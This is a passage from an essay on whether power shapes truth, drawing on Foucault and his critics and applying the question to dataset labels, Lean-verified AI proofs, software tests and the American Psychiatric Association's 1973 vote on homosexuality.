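One of their examples is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used since the 1990s. Its creators shrank the images from 128 × 128 pixels to 28 × 28 because computers of the time were slow. Researchers have since trained thousands of models on digits of only that size, so anyone who uses one today must first shrink a modern scan. Nothing about handwriting required the smaller size, but shrinking the images didn't make any of the labels wrong, because if the writer wrote a seven, "7" is the correct label at either size.

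An instrument's design can be contingent, meaning it could have been different, without making its readings subjective. Somebody chose the mercury in a thermometer, the width of the tube and the length of a degree, and Fahrenheit and Celsius chose different scales. But 39°C and 102.2°F are the same temperature, so a nurse who gets those readings from two thermometers has measured the same fever.

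Högberg and colleagues answer four objections, but not this one. The closest objection is that datasets are the best available representations of natural facts and are "not constructed". They reply that different choices would have led to a different ground truth. This shows that datasets are constructed, but a constructed dataset may still be the best available representation.

Another objection treats experts as oracles who are always right, or as sensors that neutrally record what is there. A good reply is that medical experts disagree with one another. But disagreement about a tumour suggests that some of the readings are mistaken, and a reading can be mistaken only if there is a fact about the tumour.

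The remaining objections are that more data would solve the problem and that documenting every choice is too much work. The replies are that no amount of data removes the need for choices, and that people need the documentation to use datasets appropriately. Realists can accept both replies. For example, a hospital with ten times as many insurance records would still have used cost as its label.

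Högberg and colleagues sometimes go beyond saying that datasets are constructed. They prefer "constructing sense" to "making sense" of data, because the second phrase assumes that a ground truth exists independently and has to be identified. Yet their examples are more realist than this vocabulary. They say that some "genuinely fresh" Martian craters were probably labelled "not fresh" in the catalogue, which is possible only if a crater's age doesn't depend on the catalogue. Likewise, they ask whether treating mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous introduced errors.

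The paper's main practical proposal is "situated reliability", the idea that a ground truth is reliable only in a particular context. The cost label fits this idea well, since it was reliable for forecasting bills but unreliable for finding the sickest patients. Obermeyer and colleagues had already compared several ground truths, as the paper advises, by trying three labels, and the comparison showed how much depended on the choice. To decide which label was best, they also needed evidence about patients' health and how the programmes help.

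Comparing ground truths sometimes shows that a result doesn't depend on one set of choices. Högberg and colleagues cite Benjamin Recht and others, who collected new test pictures for ImageNet in 2019 and found that changes in sampling could greatly affect accuracy. They also found that models that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one, so the models' ranking largely didn't depend on how the pictures were chosen.

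People can also use a ground truth without believing it. Högberg and colleagues mention a benchmark for personalised cancer treatment that stayed in use despite doubts about its accuracy, because the field had no other working benchmark. Its users accepted it in practice but could still wonder whether it was right, which would be hard to make sense of if being correct only meant being accepted.

### Proofs that a computer checks

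Foucault thought physics and chemistry were too hard a place to start asking about power, and mathematics is harder still. In early 2026, OpenAI tried ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. It wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review", so the label "correct" depended on a few specialists' judgement. By autumn, AI systems could often translate such proofs into the language of the proof checker Lean.

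A very short theorem in Lean looks like this:

`theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The part between the first colon and `:=` is the statement, and `rfl` is the proof that both sides come to the same value. A small program called the kernel checks the proof against the definitions and axioms. If someone changes the 4 to a 5, the kernel rejects the proof, whoever submitted it.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, describes the aim as removing "expertise and persuasion from the picture". The proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up tens of thousands of pages. The column reports that the company Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers while translating the classification into Lean. All were minor and correctable, but journals had accepted the papers without catching them.

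In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. The conjecture limits how long waves can stay sharply focused. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). The new proof covers every dimension. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, and has published both.

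OpenAI had good reason to want the proof to be correct, and it has more money than any mathematics department to choose the problem, run the models and publicise the result. It could even alter its own copy of Lean to accept anything. But other people can run the original version on the published files, and OpenAI's money can't change the result they get.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* also reports a second result, which bears more directly on whether experts can all be wrong. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is, roughly, that the time needed to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of variables. According to 杨, computer scientists widely believed it, and hundreds of papers relied on it. OpenAI's system disproved it, and the disproof passed Lean's check.

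If a dataset of mathematical statements had labelled the hypothesis "true" in September, nearly every expert would have accepted the label, but it would have been wrong. Two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are now helping to lead efforts to study and explain the disproof. They had more authority on the subject than almost anyone, but they could not make the hypothesis true.

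### What Lean leaves open

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches its title. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a mistake here causes no error message and results in a true theorem that isn't the one people wanted.

For example, the ternary Goldbach conjecture holds that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, such as 11 = 3 + 3 + 5. Suppose a translator defines "prime" carelessly, so that 1 counts as a prime. Then 11 = 5 + 5 + 1 would count as well, and the statement would be easier to prove. Lean would accept a valid proof of this weaker statement, and a headline might announce that someone had proved the conjecture. (Harald Helfgott announced a proof of the real conjecture in 2013, and it passed a formal check in November 2026.)

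Checking translations of mathematics into formal statements takes time. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Quanta Magazine puts the share with formal proofs at about a third. It also reports that a May paper from Meta, which claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks, was full of errors, but that experts were satisfied with Axiom's later translations.

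A Lean proof may also cover less than the announcement that comes with it. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space that has the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof of this counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The accompanying papers also argue that infinitely many such spaces exist. Someone who labels all the papers "checked in Lean" would be wrong about this second result.

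Mathematicians also choose the axioms. The ten results that noze examined rely on Lean's three standard ones, which include a version of the axiom of choice. A minority of mathematicians reject that axiom because it implies that certain objects exist without giving a way to construct them. They can still agree that the theorems follow from the axioms, which is all Lean checks.

Power has the most influence over which problems are chosen. A company with enough computing power can largely decide which questions get answers this year. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model 4,000 problems. They count 90 of the 372 results among a "top 500" of open problems, but AI systems drew up that ranking. Anthropic (2026) expects the evaluation of AI to move from solving problems to working out which problems are worth solving, which a proof checker cannot determine.

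A proof can also be correct without being useful. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that one of OpenAI's papers spends pages on routine preparation and then introduces its main idea without comment. The paper came with a Lean proof, but Yuen writes that this "doesn't give me any understanding". OpenAI itself describes its October manuscripts as "raw research data". Mathematicians can agree that the theorems are true and still disagree about whether to reward such work.

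### Programs that pass their tests

A software test compares a program's output on a chosen input with the expected answer. AI developers use the results as training labels, and many coding benchmarks count a program as correct if it passes every test.

Suppose a model has to write a program that recognises leap years, and it writes one that answers "leap year" whenever the year is divisible by 4. In the Gregorian calendar, a year that ends in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

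| Test | Correct answer | Program's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | not a leap year | not a leap year | pass |
| 2024 | leap year | leap year | pass |
| 2028 | leap year | leap year | pass |
| 1900 | not a leap year | leap year | fail |

If the developer wrote only the first three tests, the program would receive the label "correct". Everyone on the project might accept that label, and the program would still be wrong about 1900. Authority does matter here, because Pope Gregory XIII introduced the leap-year rule by decree in 1582, and no deeper fact about 1900 could show that he chose the wrong rule. But once the rule exists, neither the pope nor the developer can make the program follow it by declaring that it does.

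Weak tests have affected real benchmarks. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Jiawei Liu and colleagues expanded the tests for HumanEval, then a popular set of programming problems, about 80-fold. Models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9% because some programs that had counted as correct failed the new tests.

Tests can also reject good programs, for instance by requiring an error message whose wording the task never mentioned. In 2024 OpenAI asked professional developers to review a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark based on real software projects. The developers flagged about 61% of the tasks because the tests might reject a valid solution. They found the problem by comparing the tests with what each task asked for. Running the tests again would not have revealed it, because the computer had already applied them exactly as written.

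## If power shapes knowledge, what is left of truth?

The developers who reviewed SWE-bench assumed that a program could be right even if the official test rejected it. If the truth claim were correct, any program that failed the accepted test would be wrong, and the reviewers would have had nothing to discover. Several philosophers have argued against this claim, often with Foucault as a target, and his defenders mostly reply that he never made it. Both sides could be right, since the arguments may refute a view that some of Foucault's readers hold but he did not.

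### Does the claim apply to itself?

Suppose that a statement is true only if the regime of truth in force accepts it. Plato argued that Protagoras, who taught that man is the measure of all things, had refuted himself. A similar argument works here:

1. The claim either applies to itself or is an exception.
2. If it is an exception, at least one statement is true whether or not a regime accepts it, so the claim is false.
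3. If it applies to itself, it is true only where a regime accepts it. Western courts and laboratories do not accept it, so by its own standard it is false there.

If a society came to accept the claim, it would count as true in that society, but people elsewhere would have no new reason to believe it.

Paul Boghossian, whose *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) is a well-known attack on relativism, thinks the traditional argument against relativism is too quick. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he allows that relativism might be true relative to a theory that everyone benefits from accepting. The reviewer replies that we must then ask again whether that possibility is itself true for everyone or only relative to some theory.

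Prado, in *Searle and Foucault on Truth*, complains that philosophers treat relativists as if they thought all beliefs were equally good. Richard Rorty, an American philosopher whom many critics call a relativist, joked that only "the occasional cooperative freshman" holds that view. Prado has a point, because every regime of truth rejects many statements. But the three steps above do not assume that all beliefs are equal.

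A relativist can also make a narrower claim. Leiter (2019), in *Foucault as a Kind of Realist*, reads Foucault as a sceptic about the authority of the social sciences. By "realist" Leiter means someone who shows people how their institutions actually arose instead of offering moral arguments, not someone who is a realist about truth. A claim about psychiatry alone would not refute itself, since a statement about the history of psychiatry is not a diagnosis. But a claim about all the human sciences might refute itself, because history is arguably one of them, and Foucault would need a reason to trust his own historical work.

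Miščević (2014), in *Reply to Snježana Prijić Samaržija and Petar Bojanić*, compares Foucault with the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. Lévi-Strauss did not ask whether the myths he studied were true, and Foucault did not ask whether past scientific theories were true. But Lévi-Strauss expected his own theory about myths to be true, while Foucault did not say whether his own theory was. In a table on Foucault's work, Miščević puts only question marks for the truth status of Foucault's theory.

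In practice, as Miščević adds, Foucault trusted his documents. He wrote that the bad pupils at the École Militaire wore brown wool. If they wore something else, he was wrong, however many readers accepted his account. Similarly, Miceli and Posada's evidence about the power of requesters depends on what their 210 instruction documents contained.

### Being true and being accepted

In his 2016 article *Nietzsche contre Foucault, la vérité en question*, the French philosopher Jacques Bouveresse relies on the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between a statement's being true and people's accepting it as true. People can accept false statements and reject true ones, so whatever makes them accept a statement need not be what makes it true. Foucault's histories describe how institutions led people to accept statements, and Bouveresse concludes that they support no conclusions about truth itself.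 On his view, the earth was already moving before anyone believed it, though historians can study how people came to believe it.

The phrase "production of truth" makes this distinction easier to miss. Marie (2017) explains in *Jacques Bouveresse, Nietzsche contre Foucault* that it can mean either revealing a truth that already existed or creating one. An annotator who types "7" under a handwritten seven produces a truth only in the first sense.

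Pascal Engel, once a fervent follower of Foucault, makes a related criticism in *Foucault et les normes du savoir* (2024). According to Boccon-Gibod, in *Does Truth Have a History?*, Engel accepts that one can write a history of the will to truth (what people have wanted from truth and how they have pursued it), but denies that truth itself has a history. He says Foucault's real subject was the "virtues of truth", such as sincerity.

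Foucault's defenders can reply that he defined truth as the rules for sorting true statements from false ones, and those rules do have a history. Bouveresse suspected that the confusion was deliberate. But according to La Vie des idées (2022), he also admitted that he was discussing what Foucault had led people to believe, not what Foucault believed. Bouveresse's argument is therefore strong against the claim about truth but weaker as evidence that Foucault made it.

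Foucault's 1981 lectures give his defenders better evidence. *Why is there truth?* (Prozorov, 2019) describes how Foucault puzzled over Stoic philosophers who urged people to confine sex to marriage. He wondered why, if people already lived that way, anyone needed to tell them to. He concluded that reality never fully explains why people make statements about it, just as the sky being blue does not explain why someone says so.

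This remark makes sense only if the colour of the sky is separate from a statement about it, which is very close to Frege's distinction. The remark also fits labelling. The sky in a street photograph is there whether or not anyone marks it, but we can't explain why a worker in Venezuela spends an afternoon outlining it without mentioning the carmaker that is paying for the labels.

Prado defends Foucault differently, by contrasting two conceptions of truth. On the "relational" conception, which he attributes to the American philosopher John Searle, a sentence is true if things are as it represents them. On the "currency" conception, which he attributes to Foucault, a sentence is true if the practices of its time and place authorize it, much as a banknote is valid where people accept it. Prado argues that Foucault was still a realist, because he did not deny that a world exists outside language.

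On this reading, Foucault does not have to say that people create mountains by talking about them. But "true" no longer means that a sentence describes the mountains correctly, so he needs another word for that, such as "accurate". The platform manager's label "not hateful" would then be true because it is current, but the annotators could still dispute whether it was accurate, just as they previously disputed whether it was true.

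Engel also objects to Foucault's late work on parrhesia, the ancient Greek practice of telling the truth at a risk to oneself. Foucault praised the courage of these speakers but offered no test of whether what they said was true. Engel thinks this leaves Foucault's readers defenceless against people who do not care about truth.

In *The architectonic of Foucault's critique*, Lorenzini and Tiisala (2023) reply that truth-telling has two roles in Foucault's work. In avowal, people tell the truth about themselves, as a patient does to a psychiatrist, and this ties them to an identity by which others can govern them. In parrhesia, someone tells an authority a truth that may undermine it. Lorenzini and Tiisala also point out that if truth were nothing but power, Foucault would have had no reason to speak of a "politics of truth".

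This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Foucault wanted to do without truth. It does not fully answer Engel, because Lorenzini and Tiisala say that Foucault cares about "attempts to speak truly", and a brave speaker can still be mistaken.

### Descriptions and the facts they describe

Boghossian thinks Rorty confused two ideas. The first is that people choose how to describe the world according to their needs and interests. The second is that there are no facts until people adopt a way of describing them. Boghossian accepts the first, which is close to the selection claim, but argues that it does not support the second.

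The philosopher Nelson Goodman had used the constellations to argue for the second idea. People made the Big Dipper by choosing which stars to group together, and he thought they make everything else in a similar way. But they needed stars to group, and Boghossian replies that every description likewise needs something to work on, which he calls "the basic worldly dough".

Researchers believe that the pharaoh Ramses II probably died of tuberculosis. The French sociologist Bruno Latour said this was impossible because Robert Koch discovered the bacillus only in 1882, and that Ramses could no more have died of it than of machine-gun fire. Searle, who reviewed Boghossian's book for The New York Review of Books, answers that people invented the machine gun but discovered the bacillus, and nobody can discover something that does not yet exist.

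Foucault sometimes wrote like this too. Miščević quotes his claim in *The Order of Things* (1966) that biology did not exist in the eighteenth century because "life itself did not exist", only living beings. Foucault may have meant that naturalists of the time had no concept of life, which a historian could check. If he meant that there was no life in reality, it is hard to see how there could have been living beings.

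A relativist might try to rescue the second idea by adding a few words to every statement, such as "According to a theory we accept, there were dinosaurs." Boghossian then asks whether it is simply a fact that we accept this theory. If it is, some facts are not relative, and it would be strange to accept plain facts about people's opinions but doubt that there are any about dinosaurs. If our acceptance is not a plain fact, the sentence needs another "according to a theory we accept", and then another, without end, so nobody could state or understand it.

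Searle's more basic objection is that the added words change the subject. Gonzalo, the Venezuelan annotator, thought that "kick the latinos out" was hateful, and his requester did not. Gonzalo was talking about the sentence, not about himself. If he had meant only "It is hateful by my standards", and the requester only "It is not hateful by ours", both could have been right and they would have had nothing to argue about.

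Some relativists would say that they are only proposing a more careful way of talking. Martin Kusch, who has defended relativism against Boghossian, considers this position too tame to deserve much debate because it leaves open that there are absolute facts. Esmkhani (2024) offers a different defence in *The strengths of social constructivism*, arguing that some of these disagreements cannot be settled by appeal to the assumptions in dispute. This may be true of philosophers arguing about the nature of facts, but it is less convincing in the case of Ramses, because a doctor can examine a mummy without first settling that argument.

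Boghossian's argument is also limited, because he grants that some facts, such as those about money, priests and presidents, depend on how people describe things. Before applying his argument to a label such as "hateful" or "disorder", someone must establish how far the facts behind the label depend on description, as with "president", and how far they are independent of it, as with "tuberculosis".

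### Galileo and the cardinal

Relativism about justification is easier to defend than relativism about facts. Galileo used telescope observations to argue that the earth moves, while Cardinal Bellarmine preferred the evidence of the Bible. Rorty asked what could show that Scripture is a poor source of evidence about the heavens. Each man could defend his source of evidence only by relying on that same source. If both defenses are circular, there may be no fact about which man was justified.

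Boghossian replies that Bellarmine relied on the same basic principles as Galileo. Bellarmine read the Bible with his own eyes, expected it to contain the same words the next day, and used logic to work out what followed from them. His trust in the Bible as a guide to astronomy therefore needed ordinary evidence too.

In *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes*, MacFarlane finds this too simple. Everyone has to balance principles that sometimes conflict, as when they see something that contradicts all their past experience. How they do this depends on what they already believe. Bellarmine could use his eyes and logic as Galileo did and still demand stronger evidence before giving up a belief he had taken from Scripture.

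Probabilities make this clearer. Suppose that what the telescope shows is ten times as likely if the earth moves as if it stands still. Galileo starts at 50%, and Bellarmine starts at 1%. Bayes' rule multiplies each man's odds by ten:

| | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo | 1 : 1 | 10 : 1 | 91% |
| Bellarmine | 1 : 99 | 10 : 99 | 9% |

Both men responded correctly to the evidence, given where they started, and in that sense, MacFarlane says, Bellarmine is no less justified than Galileo. But two more independent observations of the same strength would also bring Bellarmine to 91%, unless he had started at exactly zero. This kind of relativism also doesn't extend to the facts, because the earth was moving whatever either man had reason to think.

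Two annotators who disagree about whether a phrase is a coded slur may both be justified, given what each has read before, even though only one of them is correct.

In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), the American philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed judging social practices, such as courtroom procedure and journalism, by whether they lead people to true beliefs. On a yes-or-no question, a person's score is their confidence in the true answer, from 0 to 1.

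Suppose a comment does contain a coded slur. One annotator is 95% confident of this and two others are 20% confident, so their average score is 0.45. If the platform lets the first annotator show the others examples, and their confidence rises to 90%, the average rises to 0.92. If a manager instead announces that the word is harmless, and the first annotator's confidence falls to 50% while the others' stays the same, the average falls to 0.30.

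A follower of Foucault would ask why the manager has the last word. Goldman could ask that too, but he could also say that the manager's announcement left the team knowing less. For that to be true, there must be a fact about how people use the word. Goldman could not score answers to a question that had no true answer, and some people would say that "Is this comment hateful?" has none.

### A history that supports truthfulness

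The English philosopher Bernard Williams used genealogy to defend the value of truth. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he imagines a small group of people who share a language and little else. Someone in a tree can see a lion that people on the ground can't, so everyone benefits if people share what they know. Sharing helps only if speakers take care to get things right, which Williams calls Accuracy, and say what they believe, which he calls Sincerity.

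Each person would do even better by relying on everyone else's honesty and lying whenever lying helped them. If people valued honesty only for its benefits, they would often have a reason to lie, and soon nobody could trust what anyone said. Williams concludes that the group needs people who value truthfulness for its own sake.

Someone who learns this can still value truthfulness, and may even value it more. By contrast, a patient might lose faith in a medicine after learning that this faith came entirely from the manufacturer's advertisements. So whether a history undermines a belief or a value depends on what the history contains.

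Williams knew his group was fictional and added chapters of real history. The larger difficulty is that the story explains why people need to be truthful with those they cooperate with, but not why they should be truthful with anyone else. A labelling company could be truthful with its clients and still hide from annotators how it calculates their scores.

Williams also noticed that modern people are committed to truthfulness but suspicious of truth. The suspicion often comes from the commitment, since people distrust official histories because they do not want to be fooled. But people can be fooled only if some things are true. La Vie des idées (2010) uses this contrast between truthfulness and suspicion of truth to explain Boghossian's position. Boghossian readily accepts the work of sociologists who look for the interests behind supposed truths, and objects only when they distrust truth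 itself.

### When an origin counts against a belief

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said the idea of benzene's ring structure came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. A daydream is poor evidence about molecules, but chemists later confirmed the ring by other means.

Even so, learning where a belief came from can be unsettling. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan calls this "genealogical anxiety", and illustrates it with the ancient Greek poet Xenophanes, who observed that people imagine gods with clothes and human bodies. He added that horses, if they could draw, would draw gods that looked like horses. His joke suggests that people would have pictured the gods with human bodies whatever the gods looked like, though it does not prove that the gods lack human bodies.

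This is the usual test for a debunking argument: would the process behind a belief have produced it whether or not it was true? Suppose that a claim has a 50% chance of being true before anyone learns what experts think of it, and that experts then accept it:

| Chance that experts accept it if it is true | Chance that they accept it if it is false | Probability that it is true once they accept it |
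|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |

In the last row, the experts' acceptance provides no evidence, so the probability is back at its starting value of 50%. Debunking a belief therefore removes a reason for it without showing that it is false.

Marie quotes Bouveresse, who goes further and writes that the more one needs power to explain why people accept a theory, the less likely the theory is to be true. Lysenko's theory of heredity, which needed Stalin's support because the evidence was against it, fits this well. But a government that makes every school teach evolution also uses power, and what it teaches is true. Bouveresse's rule works best for theories that have had a fair chance to persuade people with evidence and failed.

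Leiter, quoted in *Pomo Periscope XIX* (Foss, 2009), criticises Foucault on similar grounds. He argues that economic, political and moral pressures can influence a science without discrediting it, as long as reliable methods remain central to explaining its practitioners' conclusions. To discredit psychiatry, Foucault would have had to show that reliable methods played little part in its conclusions, and Leiter says Foucault offers little beyond "suspicion". Foucault's own history of the Paris hospital, where the doctors' authority helped medicine to advance, supports Leiter's argument.

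Some of Foucault's defenders reply that he was not trying to debunk anything. Harcourt (2022), in *Five Modalities of Michel Foucault's Use of Nietzsche's Writings*, cites Amy Allen and Colin Koopman, who call Foucault's histories "problematizing". A problematizing history shows that a practice people took for granted raises difficulties they had not noticed. It can do this even if all their beliefs about the practice are true.

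*History and the Critique of Social Concepts* argues that many genealogical arguments do commit the genetic fallacy, but that a history can still be a good way to criticise a concept rather than a claim. For example, a dataset might label both a boy who stole bread and a boy who attacked a teacher "delinquent", and both labels might be correct by the dataset's own rules. A historian who explained why officials began to group such boys together would give readers a reason to question the category, even without finding a wrong label.

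Rahman (2018), in *Falsifying Foucault?*, suggests that Foucault may have meant something more modest, that some official claims about topics like health, disease and gender lack the scientific support people think they have. Rahman considers this sensible but far from a revolution in the theory of truth. Readers can test this modest claim on one of psychiatry's best-known labels.

### The American Psychiatric Association's vote of 1973

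The American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder in its first diagnostic manual, in 1952, and kept it in the second, in 1968. From 1970, gay activists disrupted the association's annual meetings. At the 1972 meeting, the psychiatrist John Fryer told his colleagues that he was gay. He wore a mask and used a microphone that distorted his voice, because he could have lost his job. In Foucault's terms, Fryer's speech was close to parrhesia, while the patients who had confessed their desires to psychiatrists had been practising avowal.

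Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist on the committee responsible for the manual, met the activists and drafted a proposal to change the classification. The APA's trustees approved it on 15 December 1973. Opponents then forced a referendum, and in 1974 about 58% of the roughly 10,000 members who voted supported the trustees.

Ronald Bayer argued in *Homosexuality and American Psychiatry* (1981) that political pressure, not scientific reasoning, led the American Psychiatric Association to stop classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1973. Activists certainly played a large part. But if we also test whether scientific reasoning produced the old label, it does much worse than the new one.

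Psychiatrists had formed their view of gay men mainly from patients. A well-known 1962 study by Irving Bieber and colleagues compared 106 gay men with 100 heterosexual men, all in psychoanalysis. Someone who studied only the heterosexual patients might have concluded that heterosexual men in general were disturbed. Psychiatrists who learned about gay men from patients would probably have called them ill whether or not they were, as in the last row of the table.

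The psychologist Evelyn Hooker had used a better method in *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual* (1957). She recruited 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men who were not in therapy, and matched them by age, intelligence and education. Experts examined the men's answers to psychological tests without knowing who was gay. They did no better than chance at identifying the gay men, and they rated about two-thirds of each group as having average or better adjustment.

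Hooker's sample was small, the inkblot test she used was crude, and her volunteers could not show how common mental illness was among gay men in general. But many psychiatrists held that homosexuality was a disorder in itself, and a few healthy gay men can disprove a claim about all of them. Her result could also have gone the other way, since the experts might have found the gay men easy to identify.

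The protests and the referendum fail the debunking test as evidence, because people object to insulting labels whether or not the labels are accurate, and a referendum counts opinions. The activists contributed to knowledge mainly by making psychiatrists look at research they had largely ignored. This fits Leiter's point, because politics can explain why the APA reopened the question in the early 1970s, while the research explains why the new answer was better.

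Whether the old label was always false also depends on what "disorder" means. Spitzer proposed that a mental disorder must regularly cause distress or generally impair a person's social functioning. Some of his opponents thought that any departure from heterosexual development was a disorder in itself. The label was correct by their definition, but only because the definition already counted homosexuality as a disorder. Being correct in that sense gave a doctor no reason to treat a man who was well.

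Spitzer had homosexuality in mind when he wrote his definition, so a critic could suspect him of choosing it to get the result he wanted. But the definition also fits depression and schizophrenia, which activists had not asked him to keep. Applying it also requires some care about causes. Employers dismissed gay men, the police arrested them and doctors told them they were ill, so some of their distress came from how others treated them. This is another example of the making claim. Counting such distress as a symptom would be like treating the lender's extra defaults as proof that its borrowers had always been risky.

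The positions in this debate give different answers about the years before 1973:

| Position | Was the old label false before the vote? |
|---|---|
| The truth claim | No. It was true as long as psychiatry accepted it, and Hooker was wrong in 1957. |
| Prado's Foucault | It was "true" in the sense of being current. The men's health was a separate matter, and the vote did not affect it. |
| Leiter's Foucault | It was false, or at least lacked the scientific support that psychiatrists claimed for it. |
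| Lorenzini and Tiisala's Foucault | Critics should also ask how the label tied men to an identity. Those who spoke out against it were still trying to speak truly. |
| Bouveresse and Engel | If it is false now, it was false then. Only psychiatrists' beliefs changed. |
| Boghossian | That depends on the definition of "disorder", but once people have fixed the definition, a vote cannot change the answer. |
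| Goldman | If it was false, a practice that relied on patients had led psychiatrists away from the truth. |
| Bernard Williams | If it was false, psychiatrists had failed in Accuracy by not looking beyond their patients. |

The truth claim implies that if the referendum had gone the other way, healthy men would have become mentally ill again in 1974 without any change in themselves. It also implies that the activists could not have said that psychiatrists were mistaken, only that they themselves wanted a different label. Yet one of their leaders, the astronomer Frank Kameny, had made a factual argument since the 1960s that psychiatrists had no valid evidence of illness.

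In 1973 the APA still kept a diagnosis called "sexual orientation disturbance" for gay people who were unhappy about their orientation, and a version of it stayed in the manual until 1987. Researchers could find out how many people were unhappy and, with more difficulty, why. But no test of an unhappy person's adjustment could settle whether doctors should try to change him or other people should treat him differently, because that was partly a moral question.

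## On what grounds can anyone object to how labels are set?

Many disputes about labels are partly moral, like the dispute over what doctors should do for an unhappy gay man. Gonzalo, the Venezuelan annotator, marked "kick the latinos out" as hateful, and the client marked his answer wrong. He thought the client was imposing its own view. But if every ground truth expresses somebody's power, labels that followed Gonzalo would impose his view instead, and switching to them would not put anything right.

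This objection differs from the charge that the truth claim refutes itself, because someone can believe in plain facts and still have no reason, beyond taking sides, to think a client ought to listen to its annotators.

### War and justice on Dutch television

In November 1971 the Dutch thinker Fons Elders brought Foucault together with the American linguist Noam Chomsky for a televised debate, transcribed in *The Chomsky-Foucault Debate* (2006). Chomsky was taking part in civil disobedience against the Vietnam War, and Foucault asked whether he did so in the name of an ideal justice or because the class struggle made it useful.

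Chomsky answered that much of what the state called illegal was lawful. A driver may go through a red light to stop a murder, and in his view a protester could likewise derail a train carrying ammunition to Vietnam. He did not claim to know what ideal justice was, but he thought people could compare the existing system with a better one and move towards it.

Foucault said that workers fight the ruling class because they want power, and that they consider the war justified because it will overthrow that class: "One makes war to win, not because it is just." He described justice as an idea that societies invented as an instrument of power or a weapon against it, and doubted that a classless society would still use the idea. He also said he could see no objection to victorious workers using violent and even bloody power against the classes they had defeated.

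Chomsky replied that he would not want workers to take power if it led to a terrorist police state. He said a revolutionary must be able to argue that the revolution is just and does more than put "some other group into power". Foucault said the workers would be abolishing class power altogether. Chomsky answered that this was a justification too. He was right, because abolishing class power appeals only to someone who already thinks class power is bad.

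Chomsky believed that justice had an absolute basis in human nature but admitted that he could not describe it. Foucault warned that people take their ideas of human nature from the society they want to judge. He said that socialists had once imagined liberated workers with the family life and artistic taste of the middle class. Similarly, a requester who defines hate as whatever offends a decent person may have only the decent people of one country in mind.

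### Norms that Foucault did not admit

Ten years later, the American philosopher Nancy Fraser made the objection in more detail. In *Foucault on Modern Power* (1981), she admires Foucault's histories and thinks they succeeded partly because he stopped asking whether power was legitimate and looked at how it worked. But he also wrote of "domination" and "subjugation" and called for resistance, so she asks, "Why is struggle preferable to submission?"

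Foucault sometimes said that he used such words as a military analyst would. Fraser answers that an analyst can report who is winning without giving anyone a reason to join either side. Foucault may instead have relied on ordinary liberal values. The prisons in *Discipline and Punish* seem wrong because they treat people as things to manipulate, which violates their dignity and autonomy. Yet Foucault tended to treat the language of rights as one more instrument of domination. Fraser concludes that his work mixes "amoral militaristic description, Marxian jargon, and Kantian morality".

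Fraser traces the confusion to Foucault's use of "power" for too many different things. All social practices have rules, and rules make some things possible by excluding others. For example, a labelling project needs a list of permitted answers, or nobody could compare the answers. Refusing to pay a worker who chooses the wrong answer is a different kind of constraint, and calling both "power" does not explain what is wrong with either. Foucault needed criteria for telling acceptable power from unacceptable power, and Fraser could not find any in his work.

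The philosopher Charles Taylor reached a similar conclusion in *Foucault on freedom and truth* (1984), where he argues that a critique implies some good that people have failed to achieve or have repressed. King (1998), in *Politics Outside the "We"*, quotes Taylor's complaint that Foucault seems to "bring evils to light" but will not say that overcoming them would promote a good. On this view, if the client wrongs Gonzalo by overruling him, there must be some better way to treat Gonzalo.

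Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher, called Foucault's histories "cryptonormative" in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985), meaning that they rest on values Foucault does not acknowledge. Lorenzini (2020) sets out the argument in *On possibilising genealogy*. Habermas took Foucault to hold that a claim to validity means no more than its effects of power. If so, the same is true of a critic's claims, and nothing distinguishes them from the claims of the people in charge. Gonzalo's complaint and the client's guide would both be bids for control, and an undecided reader would have no reason to prefer either.

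Habermas also accused Foucault of the genetic fallacy. Rudi Visker, a philosopher who defends Foucault, replies in *Habermas on Heidegger and Foucault* (1992) that power, on Foucault's account, selects which statements people consider but does not make them true. But Visker concedes much of what Fraser wanted. He says it is a mistake to oppose something merely because it involves power, since there could be no true statements without some limits. A critic has to separate these necessary limits from the ones that could have been different.

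### Refusing to be governed like that

Foucault had given part of an answer before these criticisms appeared. He lectured on the question "What is critique?" to the French Society of Philosophy on 27 May 1978 (Progressive Geographies, *Michel Foucault, What Is Critique? & The Culture of the Self*, 2024), and the text is in his *The Politics of Truth* (2007). He said that from about the fifteenth century Europeans became preoccupied with how to govern children, beggars, armies, cities and their own minds. They also began to ask how they could avoid being governed "like that", for those purposes and by those rulers.

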